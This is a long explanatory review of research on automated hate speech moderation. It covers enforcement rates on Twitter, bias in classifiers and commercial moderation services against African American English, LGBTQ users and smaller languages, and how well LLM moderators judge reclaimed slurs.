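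Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured this kind of failure without relying on users' memories. They drew samples from all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, and three native speakers judged each sampled tweet against Twitter's own rules. Random samples totalling 240,000 tweets in eight languages contained 706 hateful ones. Five months later, the team checked which tweets were still online.

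| Kind of tweet | Gone after five months |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 20% |
| Adult content | 50% |
| Scams | 56% |

The 20 per cent may overstate how much Twitter removed, because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Less than half of it came from account suspensions, which are certainly Twitter's doing. Twitter suspended 8.4 per cent of the users who had posted hate speech and 8.2 per cent of those who had not. Once the researchers allowed for other features of the tweets and the users who posted them, a hateful tweet was no more likely to disappear than a neutral one. Explicit calls for violence disappeared at a similar rate, with 12 of 60 gone, and the hateful tweets that drew the most attention were, if anything, the least likely to disappear.

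Only about 0.3 per cent of tweets were hate speech. A typical user would have seen roughly one hateful tweet every two days, but French and Turkish speakers would have seen about one a day. Some small samples suggest that users outside rich countries are less protected. In Nigeria, 4 of 51 hateful tweets were no longer online, compared with 8 of 52 in the United States. The differences between countries were only marginally significant, and the Nigerian sample was not specifically of Hausa, so these results do not confirm Makut's suspicion that writing in Hausa helps people avoid moderation.

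The most common targets were race, ethnicity or national origin, followed by gender. The definition covers attacks on any race, religion or gender, including dominant ones, so the 80 per cent that stayed up is not a figure for marginalised groups alone. It is still strong evidence that Twitter offered its users little protection. Twitter was not unusual, since Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed only about 5 per cent of hateful content in 2021.

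Reporting abuse doesn't necessarily help. Appelman (2023), in *Disparate Content Moderation*, interviewed about ten European organisations that work on issues such as transgender rights, sex work and abortion. They described platforms that did not respond to reports, and said that success often depended on knowing someone inside the company. The sample lacks Muslim, migrant and anti-racist groups, so it may miss much of what religious and ethnic minorities experience.

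All the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied were posted before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Blackwell (2025) reports in *Content Moderation Futures* that Musk cut nearly a third of the trust and safety team and reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts. Blackwell also cites research finding that the average proportion of hate speech quadrupled in the following weeks, though a few weeks of data can't show whether the increase lasted.

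Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. Mark Zuckerberg promised to drop restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, and Kojah and colleagues note that users may now post derogatory language about LGBTQ people. Meta also significantly reduced automatic detection, according to Blackwell. The rule change makes error rates harder to compare over time, because an insult that Meta used to forbid and now permits no longer counts as a false negative. The measured error rate can therefore fall while a gay user sees more insults. To find out what such users face, researchers would have to keep applying one definition of hate, as Tonneau and colleagues did for their single day.

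### Person or machine?

Most of this evidence can't show who or what made a decision. In Haimson and colleagues' second survey, 68 per cent of those who had lost content thought that the platform had removed it, 23 per cent blamed a volunteer moderator or group administrator, and 14 per cent were unsure. "The platform" could mean a classifier, a human reviewer or both in turn. The owner of a company that makes prosthetics for transgender people told Kojah and colleagues that Facebook's "bots" remove its product pictures before any person has looked at them. He may well be right, but he can't check. Software may also not be the only source of error. Tonneau and colleagues cite an experiment in which both people and machines silenced users who described encounters with racism.

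Self-reports also miss moderation that users never noticed, such as a hidden comment or the removal of an old video. They can also overcount, when someone blames moderation for a post that failed to attract readers. If transgender users watch more closely for removals because they expect them, that could explain part of the gap between 46 and 26 per cent, rather than a difference in how they are treated.

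Company insiders can answer some of these questions because they can see which system acted on which account. Haimson and colleagues recount that in 2019 Facebook's researchers examined a proposed set of automated rules for disabling Instagram accounts, and found that the rules were 50 per cent more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users'. The researchers' superiors halted the research, and the company later introduced a similar set of rules without testing it for racial bias.

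## How do classifiers come to make more mistakes about some groups?

A classifier can learn from its training examples to treat some groups more harshly, even if nobody writes race or sexuality into it. When the platform applies its threshold, that difference leads to wrongful removals for one group and missed abuse for another.

### From examples to a removal

To build a classifier, a team first collects posts, often tens of thousands. Because a random sample would contain very little hate speech, teams often search for posts with known slurs instead. People then label each post, for example as abusive or harmless, and often see only its text. In training, software adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The finished classifier gives every new post a score between 0 and 1, which the platform compares with its threshold.

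The simplest classifiers have one weight for each word. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers of roughly this kind. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ appears in the post and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the word's weight, and $b$ is a starting value. In an invented training set, 80 of the 100 comments that contain the word "gay" are abusive, against 10 per cent of all other comments. If no other word tells the classifier anything, training arrives at a $b$ of about −2.2 and a weight of about 3.6 for "gay". The sentence "I am a gay man" then scores 0.8, and a platform with a threshold of 0.7 deletes it.

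Perspective API, a free service for scoring the toxicity of comments that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, gave high scores to harmless statements, including "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed how imbalances in the training data can produce this kind of error. This can happen even when the comments are labelled correctly. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes a case in which most of the training comments that named a race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to treat those words as a sign of toxicity.

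Newer classifiers are neural networks that take the surrounding words into account. They can learn that a word is abusive in one sentence and harmless in another if the training data contains enough examples of both uses.

### Labels from people who don't know the dialect

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) names three sources of bias: skewed samples, the mix of people who use a site, and the prejudices of those who label its posts. The best-known evidence on labelling concerns African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared phrases that speakers of African American English consider equally harmless. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 per cent.

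Sap and colleagues then trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. On one collection, the classifier marked 46 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9 per cent of those in the English typical of white Americans. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94 per cent against 88. Crowdworkers had labelled most of the collection offensive, particularly the tweets in African American English, so a classifier that called nearly everything in African American English offensive usually matched their labels. If some of those "offensive" labels were mistaken, the true false positive rate was even higher than 46 per cent.

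The researchers also tested whether thinking about a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race changed labellers' judgements. Crowdworkers given neither prompt said that 42.5 per cent of a set of tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1 per cent among those told the likely dialect and 30.1 per cent among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The experiment can't show which labels were correct, and some people may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But a platform that tells its labellers the dialect will train a different classifier from one that doesn't. The labellers' own views matter too, since *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs.

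Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. One classifier flagged as offensive 17 per cent of tweets by people whose vocabulary resembled that of mostly Black neighbourhoods, against 6.5 per cent for mostly white ones. The crowdworkers who labelled its training tweets were told not to judge a tweet by any particular word, but this evidently didn't prevent the gap. The comparison counts flags rather than errors, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote. However, the gap usually shrank without disappearing when the researchers compared only tweets that shared a particular offensive word.

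### Too few examples

A classifier trained on little abuse in a language can miss even blatant insults. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

Thin data doesn't always push a classifier in the same direction, though. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems on sentences in eleven languages that native speakers had written or checked. Their harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, for instance because they quoted hate in order to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swear words. One of the systems was a toxicity classifier, whose typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the same threshold of 0.5 in both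 languages, it made these mistakes:

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| French | 42% | 54% |
| Portuguese | 58% | 25% |

The classifier was not trained on Portuguese, but it was not trained on Dutch or Polish either, and it flagged fewer harmless sentences in those two languages than in English. Speakers of an under-represented language may therefore have harmless text flagged or harmful text missed, depending on whether the classifier scores their language too high or too low.

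Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems, and they argue for software that recognises harmful behaviour rather than harmful vocabulary. Their test shows that existing systems do much worse than native speakers, but not that the software they propose would do better.

### What a separate threshold would cost

Giving a group its own threshold seems a natural way to correct its scores. In another invented example, a platform uses one classifier and one threshold for posts by a majority and a minority. For every 10,000 permitted posts from each group, it wrongly removes 200 by the majority and 600 by the minority. The platform then raises the minority's threshold until its figure also falls to 200.

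| | Permitted posts removed, per 10,000 | Abusive posts caught, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, threshold 0.70 | 200 | 80 |
| Minority, threshold 0.70 | 600 | 80 |
| Minority, threshold 0.85 | 200 | 55 |

The false positive rates are now equal at 2 per cent, but the platform catches far less of the abuse that members of the minority write. If members of the minority mostly talk to one another, many of those who get their posts back also lose protection. Sabadin and colleagues make the same point about dialects, and warn that the opposite remedy, lowering the threshold for a poorly served language, silences more of its speakers.

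Whether raising the threshold is worthwhile depends partly on how common abuse is. If the minority writes 100 abusive posts for every 10,000 permitted ones, the higher threshold saves 400 permitted posts and leaves 25 more abusive ones online, a ratio of 16 to 1. If abuse is ten times as common, the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1. It also depends on what the posts say, since keeping 16 jokes online may outweigh missing one crude insult but not one credible threat. A platform could raise the threshold for insults but not for threats.

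This happens because the classifier is worse at telling abuse from harmless speech when the minority is writing. If every score for the minority had simply been 0.15 too high, a threshold of 0.85 would have caught the same 80 abusive posts as before and wrongly removed only 200 harmless ones. A separate threshold can correct scores that are uniformly too high or too low, but it can't make the classifier better at telling abuse from harmless speech. The classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested had both problems. Its scores were too high in some languages and too low in others, and in every language it did little better than chance at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones.

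A separate threshold also requires the platform to know who belongs to the group. Software can usually identify a language from the post, but for sexuality, disability or race, the platform would have to ask its users or guess. Asking means building a list of gay or disabled users, which could do serious harm if it leaked or a hostile government demanded it. People who prefer not to answer would stay under the old threshold.

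Guessing from the text creates other problems. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) notes that dialect detection is contested and can act as a proxy for race. As Davidson and colleagues point out, many African Americans don't use African American English, and some of its users are not African American. A lenient threshold for the dialect would therefore miss some of the people it was meant for and cover outsiders who imitate the dialect to mock its speakers.

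Even a correct guess would not settle the case of the Pride clip, because a gay man can also use a reclaimed slur to insult another gay man. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues want future tools to accept information about the sender, the target and the conversation. They acknowledge that this means holding more personal data about the people least able to bear the risk.

### Moderation services for hire

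Companies that don't want to build a classifier can rent one. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues audited five such services in 2024, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw (Perspective). They sent about five million queries, using English text from four research collections, and compared the results for eight groups: women and Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ and Muslim people. Every service made many mistakes, but the mistakes differed between services. The table covers two of the collections, one with a lot of implicit hate, such as stereotypes, and one of short posts with explicit hate.

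| Service | Implicit: harmless flagged | Implicit: hateful missed | Explicit: harmless flagged | Explicit: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 13% | 25% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 50% | 22% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 32% | 42% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 53% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 22% | 55% | 42% | 21% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be on a real platform, because even the harmless posts in such collections tend to be about sensitive subjects. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers reviewed a sample of apparent errors, they judged that, depending on the service, 2 to 13 per cent of the false positives were hateful and 7 to 12 per cent of the misses were not.

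The services tended to over-moderate text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, though only half of the 400 were toxic. A site that relied on it could hardly host a discussion of Judaism. The services often missed hate against disabled people and, to a lesser extent, hate against Asian and Latino people.

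To measure the effect of group names, the researchers took thousands of sentences and swapped only the group, for example replacing "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian", so any change in the score had to come from that word. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the score on every service, and "gay" raised it much more than the broader label did. Terms for Latino people mostly lowered it compared with terms for white people. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few attacks on Latino and Asian people. If so, a classifier scores a group's own posts too high when the group's name appears mostly in abuse in the training data, and misses attacks on the group when its name seldom appears in abuse.

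The review of individual errors supports this. Neutral sentences that only mentioned a group made up 27 per cent of Microsoft's false positives in the sample and 20 per cent of Amazon's. Posts that opposed hate speech accounted for another 6 to 9 per cent on each service, and reclaimed slurs for up to 10 per cent. Implicit hate was a leading cause of missed hate speech on every service. Amazon's service also missed slurs for Jewish people, apparently because it didn't recognise them as names for a group.

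Most of the services gave customers little help in choosing a threshold. Google told customers not to rely on its scores for accuracy. Only Perspective offered detailed advice, and it warned that a comment scoring 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.7. The score measures the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, so a mildly rude comment can score higher than a veiled threat.

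### The end of Perspective

Perspective, the most open of the five services, is shutting down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment sections.

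Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's Perspective classifier and found repeated evidence that it over-flagged African American English, reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ content. After nine years, researchers outside Jigsaw still can't tell whether the cause was the labellers, their instructions or the comments they saw, because Jigsaw never documented who the labellers were. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of text snippets with a later version, the number marked toxic fell by 49 per cent. A website that kept the same threshold would have removed far fewer comments of that kind after the update, without deciding to.

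This criticism arose partly because Jigsaw published its own bias tests, while its competitors have published much less. Switching to a rival may therefore replace known biases with unknown ones. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying the tool after its shutdown.

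### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch streamers can switch on AutoMod, which holds suspect chat messages for the streamer or a volunteer moderator to review. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited it by creating channels that only they could see and having bots post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets. They set all four discrimination filters (disability; misogyny; race and religion; sexuality and gender) to their strictest level.

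AutoMod caught 22 per cent of the hateful messages overall, but only 6 and 7 per cent in the two collections of implicit hate. In a third collection, it let through four-fifths of the messages that every labeller had considered offensive. It also blocked 16 per cent of harmless messages overall, so it wasn't simply strict or lenient.

The researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained slurs, and replaced each group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110, so the slurs made the difference. AutoMod also seemed to ignore the conversation around a message. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent on their own, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones.

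Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering sense or as terms of endearment if the intent is clear. To test whether Twitch's AutoMod tool allows such uses, researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs, and had a language model write harmless sentences around them, some educational and some empowering. AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest. Because the test used only 20 phrases, all chosen for being sensitive, these rates are a poor guide to how often AutoMod blocks harmless messages in ordinary chat. But a disabled streamer who discusses disability with viewers may see this kind of message every day.

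Stricter AutoMod settings do little to help a streamer whose chat fills with abuse. Once AutoMod was on, they raised the share of hateful messages caught by only about one percentage point. The settings control how strictly AutoMod applies what it has learned, and it has evidently learned little about hate without slurs. Good volunteer moderators can release the harmless messages it holds back, but they will have to catch most of the implicit hate themselves.

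### Repairing the data and the labels

When a group's name appears mostly in abusive comments, the obvious fix is to add harmless examples that contain it. In the invented training set, adding 300 harmless comments containing "gay" would cut the abusive share of comments with that word from 80 in 100 to 80 in 400. "I am a gay man" would then score 0.2 instead of 0.8, well below the threshold. Abusive comments with the word may score lower too, unless the classifier finds other signs of abuse in them. In the tests by Dixon, Li and colleagues, balancing the data in this way reduced the bias without harming the classifier's overall quality.

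This may partly explain why neutral mentions of a group made up only 6 per cent of Perspective's false positives in the 2024 audit, a far smaller share than on the other services. But Perspective still flagged reclaimed slurs. Harmless examples of those are harder to collect because friends often use them in private, and a labeller from outside the group may mark them as hate.

Other researchers have tried to remove the bias during training without changing the labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) describes a method that trains a classifier to disregard signs of African American English when it judges a tweet. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested two other approaches on a collection of 86,000 tweets. The neural network they started with judged 94 per cent of test tweets correctly, but flagged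 86 per cent of the harmless ones that contained a slur or other possibly offensive word for a minority. The 86 per cent figure is imprecise because nearly all the test tweets with such words were labelled toxic, leaving few harmless ones to measure. A similar shortage of harmless examples in the training data probably helps to explain the errors.

One approach taught the model to rely less on a list of swear words, which cut false positives on those words but lowered overall accuracy to 90 per cent. The other approach discarded the two-thirds of the training tweets that were easiest to classify. Accuracy stayed high, and the model made fewer mistakes about plain words such as "gay" or "Muslim", but it did little better on swear words and slurs. With both approaches, the models still flagged tweets in some dialects disproportionately often.

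Changing the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite tweets from African American English into the English typical of white Americans. If their classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. A model trained on the new labels showed less bias against the dialect and against Black authors. This was a small proof of concept, and its weakness is that it still judges tweets by how they read in white Americans' English. The translation could also tone down a tweet that was abusive. People who speak the dialect could relabel the tweets directly, though this would cost far more.

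Anyone who tries such a fix also needs enough test posts to tell whether it worked. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a classifier has the same true error rate of 10 per cent in ten languages and is tested on 100 posts in each, the best and worst languages will still appear to differ by about nine percentage points by chance. Reliably detecting one language whose error rate really is ten points higher takes about 200 harmless and 200 hateful posts per language. For a small community, the test set may use up most of the labelled posts, leaving few to train on.

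## Do large language models understand marginalised users' speech better?

Correcting a classifier takes new labelled examples. A large language model seems not to need them, because its training text already includes much of what marginalised people write, and a platform can tell it in plain words that reclaimed slurs are allowed. Tests so far only partly support this. The models often know what a community's words mean, but they are much less reliable at judging whether a particular post uses such a word in a friendly or contemptuous way, which members of the community often disagree about too.

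### A policy written in words

An LLM moderator works from a prompt that contains the platform's policy, then the post, then an instruction on how to answer. The policy might be "Remove slurs that attack people for their sexuality. Allow slurs that members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud sense." The post here is the caption of the Pride clip. The model continues the prompt word by word, as a chatbot does, and the continuation is the decision. Depending on the instruction, it may be a verdict alone, a verdict with a reason, or the name of the broken rule.

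Some systems produce a probability instead. Google's moderation model ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a post breaks the policy in the prompt. The software then compares the scores, $z$, that the model gives to the two words:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

If "Yes" scores one point higher than "No", the probability of "Yes" is 73 per cent. The platform still has to set a threshold, as with a classifier, and can use the probability to pick posts for human review.

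A platform can change this policy without retraining the model, but the model has to interpret the new wording. Chance and Chang (2026) point out in *Policy Over Purpose* that ShieldGemma's hate speech policy explicitly forbids racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur fits both clauses. A new reviewer could ask a supervisor which clause takes priority, but the model only returns a probability, and the platform may never notice the conflict.

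Some LLM moderators don't allow this kind of editing. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, learned its categories of harm in training and only answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful. Its developers never defined its category for toxic language and hate speech, so platforms have no definition to read or edit.

### Asking the people who use the words

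Researchers testing whether a model reads reclaimed slurs correctly usually get the correct answers by asking members of the group each slur targets. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found that this may not produce one right answer. They collected 100 posts for each of three slurs, the f-word for gay men, the n-word for Black people and the b-word for women. Twenty-one people from these communities judged the posts, six each for the f-word and the n-word and nine for the b-word.

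The table shows how far they agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Researchers consider 0.8 high. The last two rows give the share of answers in favour of a moderation model reporting the post as hate speech.

| | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the use was derogatory | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
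| Agreement on whether the use was reclaimed | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Would report it if a group member wrote it | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Would report it if an outsider wrote it | 56% | 56% | 54% |

For the f-word and the n-word, annotators were about twice as likely to want the same post reported when they imagined an outsider writing it. A moderator that sees only the text has to treat both cases alike.

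Some of the disagreement came from missing context, as annotators saw no profile picture, audience or conversation. When one tweet mocked women for wanting "a lemonade moment", one annotator took it as a reference to Beyoncé and another found it meaningless. The questions also caused trouble, because annotators had to assume that a group member had written each post and then decide whether the use was reclaimed, even when they couldn't imagine a group member writing it. A few posts used the b-word to mean a dog or the f-word to mean cigarettes.

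Other disagreements would probably remain no matter how much context was available. A trans interviewee said they had not reclaimed the f-word because they saw it as belonging to cisgender gay men. Others linked their views to where they grew up, since a person's family or school may have used a word only as an insult.

The researchers recruited annotators through networks such as Queer in AI and Black in AI and did not train them, so other members of these communities might agree more or less than these annotators did. Still, the results weaken the idea of a single correct label. If four annotators call a post reclaimed and two call it an attack, a majority vote labels it "reclaimed", and a model that calls it an attack is marked wrong. Some gay men will probably disagree with any rule a platform adopts for the Pride clip.

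### Eight models and three slurs

Chance and Chang gave the same 300 posts to eight language models, with Perspective as a baseline. Four of the models are made for moderation: ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Meta's LlamaGuard 3 and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation. The other four are related general-purpose models: Gemma 2, WildChat, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. The researchers expected the general-purpose models to handle context better, but found no consistent difference. ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, for example, while WildGuard did worse than every other system.

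Each system's output had to become one of two labels, reclaimed or derogatory, which the researchers compared with the annotators' majority vote. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of posts on which the model and the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Correcting for chance matters because about 59 per cent of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a model that called every post reclaimed would agree with the annotators on 59 per cent of them, but its kappa would be 0. A model that called half of the posts reclaimed and agreed with the annotators on 65 per cent would have a $p_e$ of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.30.

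For the three slurs combined, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were right more than 59 per cent of the time, and only when the researchers gave them a fuller prompt. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the highest, Llama 3's, was 0.04.

LlamaGuard 3 flagged many posts with the f-word or the n-word even when the annotators considered the use reclaimed, and it nearly always classified them as hate. Its published definition of hate covers speech that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which a friendly use doesn't do. Omni-Moderation also made the opposite mistake, giving many derogatory posts with the b-word hate scores near zero.

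The fuller prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use and described eight contexts, such as quotation and sarcasm. It helped GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma instead got an extra line in its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

Much of ShieldGemma's gain came from becoming more lenient towards all posts. The added line lowered the average violation probability the model gave to reclaimed posts by 0.13, and to derogatory ones by 0.06. For the n-word, the two reductions were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.13. The effect is close to raising the threshold for everyone, which scores well when most of the test posts are reclaimed. A platform with a higher proportion of abuse would gain less from the added line and miss more attacks.

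The definitions changed the models' explanations more consistently than their verdicts. Without the definitions, the explanations cited details such as emojis, hashtags and who held power over whom. With the definitions, they mostly repeated words from the prompt, such as "pride" and "camaraderie". A platform could paste these explanations into notices to users, but they are poor evidence that the models weighed the posts.

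### What the models were not told

The annotators and the models did not answer quite the same question:

| | Told to suppose that a group member wrote the post? | Given definitions? |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Yes | Yes |
| Models, plain prompt | No | No |
| Models, fuller prompt | Yes | Yes |
| ShieldGemma, added line | No | No, only that reclaimed use is allowed |

With the plain prompt, a model might label a post derogatory on the assumption that a hostile outsider wrote it. That assumption is reasonable for an anonymous post, but the label counted as an error, so the poor scores with this prompt don't by themselves show that the models misunderstood the language. The fuller prompt added both the definitions and the author's group, so either could explain the improvement in some models. Chance and Chang credit the definitions but don't test the two separately.

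The labels may also be too unreliable to show how well the models understand posts containing the n-word. Annotators agreed most about the b-word, less about the f-word and no better than chance about the n-word, and the models also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. Chance and Chang suggest that the models may reflect whose language dominates their training data, which fits the bias against African American English in older classifiers. But if six Black annotators agree no better than chance, a different six might well produce a different majority vote, and even a model that understood every post would score badly. With only a hundred posts per slur, kappa can also move by about 0.2 in either direction by chance.

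Some of the comparisons between systems are unfair too. The researchers counted a LlamaGuard 3 verdict of "unsafe" as "derogatory", whatever the reason. WildGuard labelled every reclaimed post a harmful request, but it is made to judge requests to a chatbot, so this result is weak evidence of how well it does that job. The paper also describes Omni-Moderation both as returning only scores and as writing out labels and reasons, which makes its results hard to interpret.

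The study still gives platforms a good reason to test a system on reclaimed language before buying it. The systems differed so much that whether the Pride clip stays up could depend on which company's model the platform chose.

If the platform knew who wrote a post, telling the model would remove one source of error. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026), a language model estimates from a tweet and its author's profile text how likely the author is to be LGBTQ, and a second model uses this estimate to judge whether a slur is reclaimed. Chance and colleagues reject this kind of prediction because it supports surveillance.

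### When the post only mentions a group

Language models also react to identity when a text contains no slur. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails (models that check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers) and four filters that developers use to clean web text before training a model on it. None of these is a social platform's moderation system, although one of the guardrails, LlamaGuard 3, is also in Chance and Chang's study. The table shows how often the guardrails flagged sentences from a public archive of web pages as unsafe.

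| Sentences mentioning | LlamaGuard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 38% | 48% | 68% |
| Cisgender people | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 30% | 43% | 57% |
| Men | 19% | 31% | 42% |

These rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary text, because every sentence compared here had already triggered at least one of the four filters. The gaps may partly reflect subject matter. One filter, a list of sexual words, matched 77 per cent of the sentences about transgender people and 49 per cent of those about cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 99 per cent of sentences mentioning Central Americans, but the sexual word list also matched 99 per cent of them, so it may have been reacting to sexual content more than to nationality.

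Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91 per cent of those that the guardrails flagged. This figure can't be treated as a platform's false positive rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and asked whether removing a text would do more harm than keeping it. All three guardrails flagged an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", which the annotators wanted to keep so that sex workers remain visible. A platform that bans such advertisements would be correct to remove it. The audit is weaker evidence that most flags on mentions of women and transgender people are mistakes than that such mentions attract more flags.

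### Do newer models do better?

All eight models in Chance and Chang's study date from 2024 or earlier, and language models have improved a great deal since. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, asked more recent ones to define queer slang and checked 200 of the answers by hand:

| Correct definitions | Word alone | Word in a sentence, with a prompt about queer slang |
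|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 90% |

Without context, the models tended to give the everyday meaning of words such as "bear". When they saw the words in a sentence, both models worked out the meaning of even "lesbotorium", which neither could define without context. Context helped these models far more than definitions had helped the older models with reclaimed slurs.

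But defining a word is easier than moderating a post. Denitto and Savoldi removed hostile and ambiguous sentences from their collection, so no model had to tell a friendly use from an attack. Some otherwise correct definitions also didn't mention that a term was reclaimed or that it could hurt when an outsider used it, which is what a moderator most needs to know. Claude could often pick out the original wording of the test sentences, a sign that its training data included similar text. It may therefore do worse on slang too new to be in that data.

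Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, on their sample of one day's tweets. It caught a large share of the hate speech only by also flagging a great many harmless tweets. Part of the reason is that hate speech is rare. Of 10,000 ordinary tweets, about 29 are hateful. A model that caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of the rest would flag 26 hateful tweets and about 200 harmless ones, a precision of 12 per cent. The classifiers in the same study were misled mainly by rude tweets that attacked no protected group, and also by tweets that quoted hate. A gay user who swears at friends, or repeats an insult to complain about it, writes this kind of post.

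Better scores on a newer test don't always mean better judgement. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Omni-Moderation reached an F1 of 0.89 on text written by language models, but the labels came from GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model. The paper suggests that this shared origin probably explains the high score. Omni-Moderation agreed poorly with the community annotators' labels.

None of these studies compares a 2026 model's judgements of reclaimed slurs with those of the people who use them. Meta claims that its newest systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but it has not said whether the test included posts with reclaimed slurs.

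### Smaller languages

The evidence is thinner outside English, and less encouraging. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tests models in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Each test pairs similar sentences, one hateful and one harmless, to check whether a model can tell an insult to a group from, for example, harmless swearing. Native speakers checked 16,415 cases, and the researchers kept the 13,579 that read naturally and on which all three speakers of the language agreed. The models did worst in Tagalog, and the tests that used slang were the hardest. The models also struggled with hate that contains no obvious insult, and with posts that repeat hate in order to oppose it.

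The test leaves out reclaimed slurs because the researchers found none in these languages, so it can't show whether a Tagalog speaker faces the same trouble as the man with the Pride clip. It also leaves out posts on which the annotators weren't unanimous, so real performance may be lower.

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested five models on derogatory speech in Bangla, and also found that understanding a term did not ensure that a model handled it safely. Asking the models to reason explicitly, or to answer as experts, did not solve the problem. All five were smaller, cheaper alternatives to companies' flagship models. A platform with billions of posts to check might well choose that kind of model, but the results may not apply to larger ones.

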